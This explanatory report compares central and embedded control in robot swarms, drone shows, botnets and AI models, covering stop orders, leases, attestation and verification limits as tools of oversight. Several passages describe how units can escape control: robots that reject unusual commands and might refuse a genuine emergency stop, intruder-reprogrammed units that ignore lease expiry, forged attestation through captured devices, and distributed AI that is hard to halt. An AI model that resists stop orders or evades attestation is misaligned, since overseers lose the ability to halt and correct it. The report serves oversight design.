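# Central and Embedded Control: How the Location of a System's Policy Affects Oversight

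## What it means to put control in a centre or in each unit

A system of many machines can be under central control, where one place works out what every machine should do and sends out the orders, or embedded control, where each machine carries its own copy of the rules and acts on them by itself. Intel's light show for the 2018 Winter Olympics was close to purely central. It used 1,218 drones, and *Swarm Robotics* (2020), a study from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, reports that an external computer commanded each of them. Researchers at Harvard built nearly the opposite by loading the same program into 1,024 robots a few centimetres wide, called Kilobots. The Wyss Institute's *A self-organizing thousand-robot swarm* opens with a computer scientist sending all of them one infrared command to form a sea star. The robots blink at one another and, over about twelve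 hours, shuffle into a five-pointed star.

A *unit* is one robot, car, computer or running AI program in a larger system. Its *policy* is the rule, program or trained neural network that turns what the unit perceives into what it does. In the notation of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a decentralised policy has the form aᵢ ~ πᵢ(· | oᵢ), which means that unit *i* draws its action *aᵢ* from its policy πᵢ, given only its own observation *oᵢ*. A *central controller* is a single place that decides what the units do while they operate, much as *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) defines a centralised system. An *embedded policy* is one that each unit stores and runs, so the unit can act without contacting a centre.

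The *overseer* is whoever tries to watch, audit, correct or stop the system. This may be its operator, a regulator, the police or a user, and their access to the system can differ greatly. The operator of a drone show owns the ground station, while police who want to shut down a botnet (a network of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely) start with no access.

### Four questions about where the policy lives

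Drone shows are less centrally controlled than they look. Skybrush, which makes software for them, describes shows in which nobody steers the drones by radio and the drones do not communicate with each other. A designer computes all the paths on a ground computer beforehand, checks them in simulation and loads one flight plan into each drone. During the show, the drones keep time by satellite clock, and the operator has three independent radio links for interrupting the flight. Whether this counts as central control depends on which of at least four questions one is asking.

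1. Which machine computes the decisions while the system runs? The answer settles whether a unit that loses contact goes on acting.
2. Which machine stores the policy? Whatever the units store survives the loss of the centre.
3. Who can rewrite the policy? This needs an *update channel*, a link over which someone can replace the policy stored in the units. It is distinct from the *control channel*, the link over which commands reach them, and a system can have either without the other.
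4. Who keeps the records of what the units did? An overseer who wants to reconstruct an accident has to go there.

Five familiar systems give five different sets of answers.

| System | Computes decisions | Stores the policy | Can rewrite it | Keeps the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone show | Ground computer before take-off; drones follow the plan | Each drone | The show's operator | Ground station and drones |
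| Robotaxi | The car | Each car | The company | The car, which sends part to the company |
| Botnet with a command server | Server picks the targets; infected computers carry out the attack | Each infected computer | Whoever holds the server | The server, if anyone logs at all |
| Hosted chatbot | The provider's data centre | The provider | The provider | The provider |
| Downloaded model | The user's own or rented computer | Each copy | Each user, for that user's copy | The user, if anyone |

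The robotaxi and the downloaded model have the same answers in the first two columns but differ in the third. A company can send every car a new driving program overnight, while a developer who has published a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained neural network, cannot recall them. The downloaded copies may still depend on something central, because running such a model at scale takes specialised computing power, which is mostly in large clusters. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats that computing power as a remaining point of intervention.

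Where a policy is made is a separate question from where it runs. The most common way to train cooperating agents is called centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, a central program may use information that no single agent will have later, such as the full state of the world or the other agents' policies. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) explains that each agent must afterwards act on its own history alone. So a policy can be trained in one place and then run in thousands of others, and its makers keep control over it there only if they also built an update channel.

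### Arrangements in between

Most real systems sit somewhere between a centre that decides everything and no centre at all. Paul Scharre (2015), in *Commanding the Swarm*, an article for the defence site War on the Rocks, put four ways of commanding a robot swarm in order, from the most central to the least:

- Centralised control: the units send information back to a central planner, which gives each of them its task.
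- Hierarchical control: "squad" leaders direct the units, and higher controllers direct the leaders.
- Coordination by consensus: the units exchange messages and settle on a solution by voting or by auction.
- Emergent coordination: each unit reacts to the others, as birds in a flock do, or to traces they leave in the environment, as termites do.

A central planner reaches a good solution sooner, but it needs enough bandwidth to gather all the information and send orders back. Voting needs less bandwidth. Emergent coordination needs no direct communication, so there are no messages between units to jam, but it may take several rounds to find the best solution, and nobody can predict exactly what the units will do.

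This ordering rests on argument rather than measurement, and it looks too neat in implying that moving control outward must make behaviour opaque. UNIDIR compared a slightly different set of architectures on five attributes, including resilience, predictability and the operator's influence, and found none that was best on all five. Its rankings are relative judgments drawn largely from interviews with experts. In one of these architectures, which the study calls behavioural control, every robot carries a library of ready-made behaviours and the operator picks which one to run. The swarm has no single point of failure, yet it stays fairly predictable, at least until it meets a situation that the library does not cover. How opaque the behaviour becomes therefore depends heavily on how simple the embedded policy is.

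Scharre's ordering has a more basic limit for an overseer, because it covers only where decisions are computed and leaves the other three questions open. Kilobots, which coordinate without a leader, belong at its emergent end. But one person can still replace the program on all of them, using an infrared transmitter hung above their table. *Kilobot* (Rubenstein, Ahler and colleagues, 2013) reports loading a new program into 100 robots this way in 35 seconds.

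Systems can also combine these models. Scharre suggests emergent coordination for tactics, central agents for moving whole squads and humans for strategy. Zhou and Hunt (2026), in *Facultative Swarming*, propose a system in which a central planner directs the robots while conditions are good, and the robots fall back on local rules when conditions are poor. If a jam in one corner of a warehouse overloads the planner, for instance, the robots there coordinate among themselves while the planner continues to direct the rest.

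The planner always orders the release, but who orders the return depends on what went wrong. After an overload, the centre can still call the robots back. After a loss of contact, or when an attacker may have taken over the centre, the robots have to judge from a local signal whether to rejoin, and Zhou and Hunt would have them reject commands that look anomalous. This is sensible protection against a hijacker, but it could also lead the robots to refuse a genuine but unusual order from an overseer, such as an emergency stop. The evidence so far covers only simulations of the overload case, in which the switching worked without flickering back and forth.

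### Watching, auditing, correcting and stopping

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) defines oversight as keeping agents' activity visible enough that responsible humans can interpret it and intervene. This involves several tasks, and a system can make one of them easy and another nearly impossible. This report separates four, each with its own measure. Together, these measures show how tractable a system's oversight is, meaning how much time, access and effort it takes.

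*Watching* means knowing what the units are doing now, and is measured by the share of units visible to the overseer. With Kilobots, this share can reach 100 per cent for simple facts such as battery level, which every robot shows as a coloured light when the operator broadcasts a query. Such visibility is only a minimum, since a screen with a thousand moving dots may show every unit without helping the overseer. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on human teams working with swarms in emergencies, argues that meaningful control also depends on how the display shows uncertainty and on whether operators can contest what they see.

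*Auditing* means finding out whether a policy, or a change to it, does what it should. The measure used here is the work needed to check one change. With a central policy, the overseer examines one copy. With embedded policies, the examination may take no more work if all the copies are the same, but someone then has to establish that they are. *Attestation*, a check by which a device proves which software it is running, exists for this purpose. Interaction between units adds more work, because a rule that looks harmless in one unit can produce unwelcome behaviour in a thousand. Zhou and Hunt note that the emergent behaviour of swarms is hard to certify formally, whereas central planners can be certified.

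*Correcting* means replacing a faulty policy with a better one. It is measured by the time until all units have the correction, so the figure depends on the slowest unit, not the average. A partial correction can be worse than none, because neither the old guarantees nor the new ones hold while only some units have changed over. Zhou and Hunt call this period a "window of vulnerability". They are describing a switch between modes of coordination, but the same problem arises when two versions of a policy have to work together.

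*Stopping* is measured by two numbers. If *L*(*t*) units are still running the unwanted policy *t* seconds after the stop order, the time to stop is the point at which *L* no longer falls, and the value of *L* at that point is the number of units still running it. *Leftover units* are units that still carry or run the unwanted policy after a stop order. For example, the overhead transmitter puts a whole Kilobot collective to sleep in a few seconds, but the program stays in every robot's memory, and each robot wakes once a minute to listen for a signal to resume. Every robot is then a leftover unit because it still carries the program, even though none still runs it. A designer can reduce the number of leftover units that still run the policy with a *lease*, a permission to act that expires unless someone renews it.

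Stopping a system quickly can be dangerous. A drone that cuts its motors in mid-air, for example, falls on whatever is below. The EU's AI Act therefore calls for a stop that brings a high-risk system to a halt "in a safe state". An AI agent that takes irreversible steps may have no safe state to return to, which is why *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) doubts that kill switches and rollbacks will always work.

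Being able to stop a system is also different from being allowed to. For *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) had two language models code about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. He kept 1,213 and found no stop in roughly 80 per cent of them. Where a stop was possible in principle, cases involving deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring mostly lacked the legal authority, while those involving vehicles, robots and agents mostly lacked the technical means. The percentages are less reliable than the split between these two gaps, because reported incidents are a skewed sample and the models coded them from short accounts. The four measures here concern the technical gap.

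### What speaks for a centre, and against it

Central control gives the overseer one place to inspect the system and one switch to stop it, which is the usual argument for it. In AI systems that work this way, a central program called an orchestrator splits up the user's request, assigns the parts to worker agents, follows their progress and decides whether to continue, revise the plan or end the work. *InconLens* (2026), which presents a tool for diagnosing such systems, uses the orchestrator's messages as a compact summary of the whole run. The summary is only as reliable as the workers' reports, but it still gives an investigator a much better starting point than having to collect many separate logs.

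The opposite intuition is that a centre is a single point that can fail, or that someone can capture or abuse. *Contingency Model-based Control (CMC) for Communicationless Cooperative Collision Avoidance in Robot Swarms* (2025) notes that a central decision-maker "must be alive and accessible by all agents". It must also be able to compute for all of them, and the computing burden often grows with the square of the number of units or faster, according to Interconnects' *Flexible Centralization in Multi-agent Learning & Control*. Designers can reduce the risk of failure by naming successors. UNIDIR gives the example of a swarm in which the robot with the lowest tail number takes over when the leader goes down. Naming successors does less against an intruder who leaves the leader running and gives it new orders.

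Scharre points out that a swarm with no central controller "cannot be crippled or hijacked in toto", though an attacker may cripple or hijack parts of it. He sees this as an advantage, but it is a problem for police trying to shut down a botnet built the same way.

The rightful holder of a central switch can misuse it or come under pressure to use it, so abuse does not require a break-in. The switch may also be unable to target only the intended users. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company had no way to sort users by nationality and, as Perez recounts, withdrew both models from everyone. Whether or not the order was justified, a single point of control made it possible to carry out but also extended its effect to far more people than it named.

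Mass failures can also occur when control is embedded in each unit. A *correlated failure* is one fault that affects many units at the same time because they share a policy or a dependency. A crashed central server can cause one, but so can a bug in a policy that a thousand units each carry. Reid and colleagues warn that when an organisation starts many AI agents from one specification, it can copy one flaw across all of them. Embedding the policy removes the shared server, but only real differences between the units would remove the shared flaw, and units that differ take more work to audit.

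The benefits and dangers of a centre both come from the units' dependence on it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that when an AI system is spread over many machines, stopping one instance stops the wider activity only if the other components depend on it or someone can interrupt them as well. If units cannot act without the centre, an overseer can stop them all by switching it off, but a power cut there stops them too. Units that can act without it keep working through the power cut, but the overseer needs some other way to reach every one of them.

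## What theory proves about stopping and checking many units

The simplest way to stop units that can act on their own is to send each one an order. But radio links and mobile networks lose messages, and the two generals problem shows that two parties cannot guarantee agreement over such a link.

### Two generals and a messenger

*Notes on data base operating systems* (Gray, 1978) introduced the puzzle, and *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) retells it. Two divisions of an army are camped on two hills above an enemy. They win if both attack at once, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals have no plan yet, and neither will attack unless he is sure the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, who needs an hour to cross the valley and may never arrive.

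Two generals will each attack only if sure that the other will too. General A sends a messenger to tell General B to attack at dawn, and the messenger arrives. B now knows the plan, but A does not know that B knows, so A will not attack. B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement, which also arrives. B cannot tell that it arrived, however, and knows that A will not attack without it. A therefore has to acknowledge the acknowledgement, and so on. The generals never attack, even though every message arrives.

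No protocol can guarantee a joint attack if messages can be lost. Suppose one did so after *k* + 1 deliveries. Whoever sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the protocol never lets one general attack alone, the other must attack even if that message is lost, so *k* deliveries would have been enough. Repeating this argument removes every message, which would mean the generals could attack together without communicating. That is impossible, because B would not know about the attack.

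Halpern and Moses restate this in terms of knowledge. In their sense, a computer knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation that fits what the computer has observed. Write *Eφ* for "everyone in the group knows φ", *E²φ* for "everyone knows that everyone knows φ", and so on. A fact is *common knowledge*, *Cφ*, when the whole endless list holds:

*Cφ* ≡ *Eφ* ∧ *E²φ* ∧ *E³φ* ∧ …

A guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge of the attack, meaning that every party knows of it, knows that the others know, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds at most one of these levels of knowledge, so no finite number of messages is enough.

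Stopping a unit is often easier than solving the generals' problem. A robotaxi can pull over as soon as it receives the order, whatever the other cars do, so one delivered message is enough. The generals' problem still applies when it is dangerous for one unit to stop alone, as with two robots carrying a beam, or when all units must switch to a corrected policy at the same moment.

Letting units stop at slightly different times helps if the link is reliable. Halpern and Moses show that strict common knowledge is unattainable in practical systems, because nobody can guarantee exactly simultaneous action, but that weaker states of knowledge are often attainable. One of these corresponds to units acting within a bounded time of one another. If a network is certain to deliver every message within two seconds, a thousand robots can all stop within two seconds of one another. *Common Knowledge,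 Regained* (2023) revises the definition of common knowledge so that this kind of reasoning still works where the traditional kind never arises. Neither approach recovers a message that the link has lost.

### A stop order to a thousand units

If an operator sends a stop order to 1,000 units and each independently receives it with probability 0.98, an average of 20 units will miss it. The chance that all 1,000 receive it is 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in a billion.

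Repeating the order fixes this quickly if the misses are independent. A unit misses three tries in a row with probability 0.02³, or 0.000008. The expected number of misses across the fleet falls to 0.008, and the chance that every unit stops rises to about 99.2 per cent.

But units often miss messages for a reason that lasts. A car in an underground garage without coverage will miss the third order as well as the first. If all 20 misses come from cars in places like that, all 20 cars are still running after three tries. A large part of a fleet can also lose contact together, as happened with the Apollo Go robotaxis that stopped in Wuhan.

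The operator can use acknowledgements to narrow down which units may still be running. If replies also get through with probability 0.98, about 960 of the 1,000 units report that they have stopped. Roughly half of the other 40 never received the order and the rest stopped but their replies were lost, and the operator cannot tell which are which.

### Leases make silence a stop signal

Under a lease, a unit stops unless it hears from the centre, so even a unit that the centre cannot reach will stop.

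Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed the idea for the more modest purpose of keeping copies of files consistent. A workstation that fetches a file also gets a lease, which is the file server's guarantee that nobody will change the file for, say, ten seconds without the workstation's approval. During that time, the workstation can use its own copy without checking with the server again. When someone wants to install a new version, the server asks every leaseholder to approve. If one does not answer, the server waits for that lease to run out and then installs the new version.

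Their method for widely shared system files is even closer to a fleet-wide stop. The server regularly broadcasts one renewal to all the workstations. To change a file, it leaves that file out of the next broadcast and waits for the term to expire. After that, no workstation still relies on the old version, even though the server has not contacted any of them about the change.

If the operator replaces the file with a lease, which permits a car to drive for a limited term, the operator can stop the whole fleet by not renewing it. Every car, including the 20 in the garage, then stops within one term. This works because the designer put the rule into every unit beforehand, which is one of the ways a group of computers can have common knowledge, according to Halpern and Moses. The generals' result still holds, since a renewal can reach some units and miss others, so that only part of the fleet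 stops. With a lease, though, a lost message causes a needless stop instead of a leftover unit.

The guarantee depends on clocks. A unit whose clock runs slow goes on acting after the centre has counted its lease as expired, whereas a fast clock only stops the unit early. Gray and Cheriton therefore shorten the lease at the holder's end:

*t*c = max(0, *t*s − (*m*prop + 2*m*proc) − ε)

Here *t*s is the term as the server counts it, *t*c the term the holder can use, *m*prop the time a message spends travelling, *m*proc the time it takes to send or receive one, and ε an allowance for clock error. The scheme also assumes that the holder honours the expiry, which a unit reprogrammed by an intruder may not do.

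The obvious drawback is that a central outage longer than the lease stops every unit. For files, short leases added little overhead. In measurements and modelling of V, an experimental operating system, Gray and Cheriton found that a ten-second lease cut the traffic for keeping copies consistent to a tenth of what it would be with no lease. Expiry is more disruptive when it halts a vehicle. If the centre has three independent tries at renewing each ten-second lease for the same 1,000 units, the expected number of needless stops is only 0.008 per term, but a day contains 8,640 terms, which makes about 69 needless stops a day. A one-hour lease with the same three tries reduces this to about one every five days and lets the fleet keep running through much longer outages. But a unit out of contact may then keep going for up to an hour after the overseer has decided to stop it.

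### Why the best joint policy is so hard to find

Where decisions are made also affects how hard it is to work out what the units should do. The standard model for this problem is the *Markov decision process*. At each step the world is in one of a finite number of states, and a decision-maker picks an action, which earns a reward and moves the world to a new state with known probabilities. The planning problem is to determine whether some policy earns at least a given total reward on average over a fixed number of steps, called the *horizon*.

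In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002) proved how much harder this becomes when several units decide separately. The results below hold for horizons shorter than the number of states. A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

| Who decides | Complexity | What the class contains |
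|---|---|---|
| One decision-maker who sees the whole state | P-complete | Problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows as a power of their size |
| One decision-maker who sees part of it | PSPACE-complete | Problems that need memory growing only as a power of their size, though the time may grow exponentially |
| Two or more, each with a separate partial view | NEXP-complete | Problems for which a computer can guess an answer and check it in exponential time |

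The gap between the first two rows depends on the claim that some PSPACE problems are harder than any in P, which is widely believed but which nobody has proved. Mathematicians have proved that P and NEXP differ, so the gap between the first and last rows is certain, and no method for the decentralised problem can be fast in every case. The exact methods probably need doubly exponential time in the worst case.

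Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, in an earlier version of the work, give the example of two robots pushing a box. Communicating takes time away from pushing, so between messages each robot must act on its own sensor readings. A single decision-maker with poor sensors can reduce its observations to a *belief state*, a probability for each possible state of the world, and plan from there. A belief state is not enough for a robot with a partner, because the robot's best move also depends on what its partner has observed and how its partner will react. The planner must therefore jointly choose how both robots will react to every possible history of sensor readings. Even with two possible readings, two actions and ten steps, each robot has 1,023 possible histories and 2¹⁰²³ possible policies, a number with 308 digits.

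The hardness proof turns a known puzzle into a team problem of this kind. The puzzle is to decide whether a huge square board can be tiled so that neighbouring tiles always match. In the team version, two agents each learn one random position on the board and name a tile for it without knowing the other's position. They lose a point if the two tiles break the rules, for example if the positions are adjacent and the tiles do not match. They can be sure of never losing only if they follow a complete, correct tiling fixed in advance, so deciding whether a perfect joint policy exists means solving the puzzle. The board can be enormous even when the problem's description is short, because twenty binary digits are enough to specify a width of a million squares.

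The planner in these proofs is a single program that knows the whole problem. The difficulty comes from where the decisions will run, so centralised training does not remove it. Accepting a nearly optimal policy does not remove it either, at least in the worst case.

Overseers may still be able to check decentralised systems, because the result concerns finding the best joint policy, and checking a given one is easier. Once the joint policy is written down, a computer can treat the whole team as one decision-maker following fixed rules and calculate the expected reward. This can still take exponential time, but the table of reactions may itself be exponentially long. For most teams of any size, however, nobody can compute the ideal behaviour, so the overseer cannot compare the robots with it.

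Many real problems are also easier than the worst case. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein identify classes of problems whose complexity ranges from NEXP down to P, including some in which the units' movements and observations are independent of one another. Robots working in separate warehouse aisles come closer to this independence than two robots pushing one box. Central control does not make every planning problem solvable. With an unlimited horizon, the problem is undecidable even for one decision-maker with a partial view, meaning that no procedure can answer every case.

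### One program, any number of robots

Inspecting one copy of a shared policy shows what the program is, but not how a group of units running it will behave, which can change with the number of units. Apt and Kozen (1986) proved in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* that no general procedure can decide whether a property holds for every number of communicating processes.

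The reason goes back to Alan Turing's proof that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. His model of a computer, the Turing machine, reads and writes symbols on a tape divided into squares. A line of *n* identical robots can imitate this machine if each robot exchanges messages with its neighbours and uses its small memory to hold one square of the tape. Together they can run any program that needs no more than *n* squares. The robots can be set to light a red lamp if the program halts and to freeze if it runs out of tape.

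If the program halts after using 40,000 squares, a red lamp appears in a line of 40,000 robots but never in a line of 39,999. So the claim "no red lamp, however many robots there are" is true exactly when the program never halts. No procedure can decide such claims for every swarm, because it would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Tests with 10, 100 and 1,000 robots therefore cannot, in general, certify a swarm of 10,000. If the overseer knows the exact number of robots and each has a finite memory, the swarm has a finite number of joint states, and a computer could in principle check them all. In practice there are usually far too many. A thousand robots with ten states each have up to 10¹⁰⁰⁰ joint states.

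The theorem does not rule out restricted kinds of swarm in which checking a small number of units, called a *cut-off*, is enough. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, look for cut-offs in swarms of simple, identical robots that can act alone, interact with their environment or all take a step together. To check a claim about any one robot, they keep that robot as it is and replace all the others with a single "abstract agent". The abstract agent records which states contain at least one robot, but not how many. The model therefore stays the same size however large the swarm is.

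This saving makes the model less precise. When a robot leaves a state, the model has no record of whether another robot is still there, so it allows both possibilities. It therefore covers everything a real swarm could do, and perhaps some things no real swarm could. A property that holds in the model holds for every larger swarm, but a failure may be one of the impossible cases, which leaves the check inconclusive. Kouvaros and Lomuscio then look for a small real swarm that can reproduce the abstract model's behaviour. If they find one, its size is a cut-off.

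Their test case is the alpha algorithm, a rule for keeping wireless robots together. A robot that drives forward and finds too few others in range turns round. Once it has enough neighbours again, it makes a random 90-degree turn and drives on. One property to check is that every robot will keep regaining contact forever, whatever the size of the swarm. *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, by the same two researchers, gives a procedure that always correctly decides whether an emergent property holds within their formal model, and applies it to a related rule called Beta.

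Verification becomes undecidable again when robots choose their actions at random. *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, by Lomuscio and Pirovano, models robots that act with given probabilities and gives only a partial procedure, which may return no verdict. Many trained policies also choose actions at random, and a large neural network is not specified as a short table of states. Cut-offs are therefore most useful for simple, hand-written rules.

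### How a swarm can prove what it is running

An overseer who has inspected one copy could ask every other unit in turn to prove that it carries the same one, but this is slow in a large swarm. In *SEDA*, Asokan, Brasser and colleagues (2015) presented what they describe as the first attestation scheme for whole swarms, in which the devices check one another and pass only totals upward. The scheme works in five steps.

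1. Before deployment, the operator gives each device its keys and a signed certificate for its software. The certificate contains a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from the program.
2. When a device joins the swarm, it exchanges certificates with each neighbour. Both check the operator's signature and agree on a secret key.
3. To start a check, a verifier sends a fresh random number to any one device. That device sends a request to its neighbours, which pass it on to theirs. Each device treats the first neighbour that asks as its parent and turns down later requests in the same round, so no device counts twice.
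4. Each device computes the hash of the software it is now running and uses it, with the shared key, to produce a code for its parent. Protected memory keeps other software on the device from tampering with this step. The parent checks the code against the hash in the certificate.
5. Each parent adds up how many devices below it took part and how many passed. The device at the top signs the final totals. The verifier accepts only if that device's own software passes and both totals equal the number of all the other devices in the swarm.

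The verifier has to check one report instead of a million, and does not need to know which device runs which program. In simulations of branching networks with up to a million devices, the run time grew only with the logarithm of the number of devices. The whole check took under two seconds with the faster of two simple processors. For the slower one, the graphs stay below 25 seconds, but they seem to leave out the final signature, which a table in the same paper lists at 56.9 seconds by itself. In long chains, the time grows in proportion to the number of devices, because each device has to wait for the next.

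Asokan and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of devices to save work. In a swarm of 100,000, a sample of about 9 per cent would be enough to estimate the share with approved software to within one percentage point, at 95 per cent confidence. Sampling is useful for a general health check but poor for finding leftover units, because a single device with the wrong software escapes a 9 per cent sample 91 times out of 100.

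A successful check shows only that the devices were running approved programs when they were measured, not that those programs are good. A hash of the program also misses attacks that leave the code intact and misuse pieces of it. If the policy is a neural network, the hash has to cover the weights as well, or an intruder could replace the network without changing the program that runs it. The scheme also treats a silent device as compromised, which is cautious but leaves the overseer with the same problem as the 40 silent units after the stop order.

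The method requires the operator to prepare the devices in advance. The owner of a robot fleet can do that, but police facing a botnet cannot, because they never had a chance to install keys in the infected computers.

SEDA also assumes that attackers work only through software. Someone who captures a device and extracts its keys can forge its result and those of every device below it in the tree. Asokan and colleagues propose having both the parent and the grandparent verify each device, which protects against a single captured device but not against two neighbouring ones. They also propose counting the swarm's members often enough to detect that a device is missing while an attacker takes it apart. But the devices then have to pass lists of names instead of totals, and in the simulations the run time grew in proportion to the size of the swarm.

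Later researchers directly challenged this assumption. *Toward a Secure and Scalable Attestation* calls a software-only attacker unrealistic for large deployments and presents a scheme whose collective result anyone can verify. *DADS* keeps only devices that run genuine code in the group. It spreads the checking across the swarm, so the scheme has no single point of failure and keeps working when the network changes shape after an attack.

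## Robot swarms and the people who supervise them

In the largest drone swarms flying today, a ground station controls every drone, although most scientists expected large swarms to organise themselves as bees do. Vásárhelyi (2026) explains why in *Drone swarms*, an article for the magazine Europhysics News, drawing on experience with both kinds of swarm. His team at Eötvös University in Hungary developed drones that steer themselves in flocks, flew 50 to 100 of them outdoors and simulated up to 5,000. The team founded a company in 2015 to sell the technology, but demand never came. The company moved into drone shows and now develops the Skybrush show software.

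### A ground station or a flock

Vásárhelyi describes central control as a ground station specifying each drone's actions, before take-off or during the flight. In a flock, the operator sets only the task, the area and perhaps a preferred speed, and the drones coordinate their routes with one another.

Vásárhelyi's case for the ground station is mostly about oversight. A single program sets all the paths, so the operator can repeat a flight exactly and monitor each drone against its plan. Such a system is easier to certify, and the cause of an accident is easier to find. When a drone in a flock turns left, an observer has no plan to compare the turn with. Central control also allows simpler and cheaper drones, whereas a drone in a flock must handle its own emergencies, including many that a human pilot corrects by eye without noticing.

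The case for flocks rests on fault tolerance and scale, since they have no central station that can fail or become overloaded. A flock's performance declines gradually as it loses members. A flock also adapts faster to local changes because it doesn't have to wait for a distant planner to recalculate.

Vásárhelyi accepts most of this but doubts the argument from scale. Ground stations already fly several thousand drones at a time, while large flocks are hard to build because many small interactions add up to chaotic behaviour. But drone shows are an easy test for central control, because the sky is empty and the designers know the whole performance in advance, unlike in a search of a burning building. Customers for shows also want precise choreography at the lowest price, so the success of central control in that market is weak evidence about other tasks. Vásárhelyi runs a company that sells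 such shows, though he started out convinced that flocks were the only future. He recommends a hybrid in which drones make local decisions only where this clearly helps, as in last-second collision avoidance.

### What happens when robots break down

Jamshidpey, Wahby and colleagues (2024), in *Centralization vs. decentralization in multi-robot sweep coverage with ground robots and UAVs*, put the usual claims about both kinds of control to the test in 2,000 simulated trials. Small wheeled robots had to visit every part of a walled square, four metres on a side, which the researchers divided into 256 cells and scattered with obstacles. They compared five methods, listed here from the least central to the most:

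- Random walk: each robot drives straight ahead until it meets a wall or an object, then turns.
- Beacons: the robots wander in the same way, but drones hovering overhead send them away when more than a quarter of them crowd into one drone's view.
- Hybrid formation: three drones, each with a limited view, organise themselves into a hierarchy and lead the robots back and forth in a line.
- Central formation: one drone that sees the whole arena leads the same line.
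- Predetermined paths: a planner divides the arena into lanes beforehand, and one drone keeps each robot on its path.

The researchers measured the share of cells that the robots visited, how evenly the robots spread their time across them, and how long a sweep took. For the two wandering methods, a sweep ended when no robot had found a new cell for a set time. In some trials, two, four or six of the eight robots broke down early, at time step 400. The table gives average results for trials with 100 obstacles.

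| Method | Steps per sweep, no failures | Cells visited, no failures | 2 robots failed | 4 robots failed | 6 robots failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 7,624 | 94% | 91% | 82% | 61% |
| Beacons | 7,612 | 92% | 89% | 80% | 54% |
| Hybrid formation | 4,101 | 100% | 81% | 62% | 42% |
| Central formation | 4,101 | 100% | 81% | 62% | 42% |
| Predetermined paths | 3,392 | 100% | 79% | 59% | 38% |

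When every robot worked, the formations and the predetermined paths covered the whole arena in about half the time that wandering took, and more evenly. Failures reduced their coverage more, because no other robot took over a broken robot's lane. With predetermined paths, step 400 comes 12 per cent of the way through the sweep. If a quarter of the robots stop at that step, they leave about 22 per cent of the arena unvisited, which is close to what happened. Wandering robots have no lanes, so when one fails, the others eventually reach the places it would have visited.

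But the random walk is slow. With four robots broken, it ran for 9,275 steps on average, compared with 3,360 for the predetermined paths. When Jamshidpey and colleagues compared the methods at equal elapsed times, the formations and predetermined paths mostly did as well as the random walk or better. With six failures, all five methods were about equal. The random walk's fault tolerance is therefore useful only when the task isn't urgent.

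The researchers point out that a planner would probably do much better if it reassigned the lanes after a breakdown. The trials show that a centre can cope with losing robots. But the researchers never made a supervising drone fail, so the trials don't show how the robots would cope with the breakdown that critics of central control worry about most.

The results on scale are similarly limited. With 16 robots, the wandering methods reached about 98 per cent coverage, while the others stayed at or near 100 per cent and were still faster. The arena did not grow with the swarm, which made crowding worse for the wandering methods. Sixteen robots are also too few to overload a central drone with messages, which Jamshidpey and colleagues suggest could happen with, say, 500.

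Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich (2026), of the German Aerospace Center, favour central control more strongly in *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms*, which concerns missions where failure could kill people. Their comparative analysis uses ratings of high, medium or low, which summarise trends in earlier studies rather than results from a field trial. They rate central control high and decentralised control low for predictability, adaptability and ease of involving a human.

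Their abstract goes further and says that central control, with backup command posts and a network offering several routes for each message, outperforms the alternatives on every measure. But even with those additions, central control is rated only medium for fault tolerance and robust communication, while decentralised and hybrid systems are rated high for both. The rating for adaptability seems to contradict Vásárhelyi, who finds flocks quicker to adapt, because the two use the word differently. The rating reflects how quickly a centre can give a whole swarm a new mission, while Vásárhelyi is referring to how quickly a drone that decides for itself can dodge a branch.

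Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich also distinguish three times at which a supervisor can act: setting limits before the mission, intervening while it runs, and reviewing it afterwards to change the next one. They think a decentralised swarm allows the first and third but is poorly suited to intervention during the mission, because nobody can follow and influence so many interacting robots in real time. Experiments with human operators suggest that live intervention is possible but easy to do badly.

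### Why one person cannot attend to every robot

Suppose a robot needs ten seconds of its operator's attention and can then look after itself for 90 seconds before its errors become too large. The operator can serve nine other robots in the meantime, and so can manage ten in all. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey, calls the time a robot can go unattended its *neglect tolerance* and the largest number of robots one person can control effectively the *fan-out*. The formula it gives for the effort each robot demands can be rearranged as

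fan-out = 1 + neglect tolerance / interaction effort

For one person to reach a fan-out of 100 while giving each robot ten seconds of attention at a time, every robot would have to operate unattended for 990 seconds, or 16.5 minutes. Some small drones' batteries don't last that long. A better communication link to the robots does not help, because the bottleneck is the person's attention.

Operators can supervise a swarm without commanding each robot separately. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) presents a system in which the operator marks regions of interest on a tablet and the robots divide the exploration among themselves. The operator's work then depends more on the number of regions than on the number of robots. The remaining tasks are mostly ones the robots cannot do. *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015) lists three: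 making up for weaknesses in the robots' programs, supplying information that their sensors cannot pick up, and telling them when the goal has changed.

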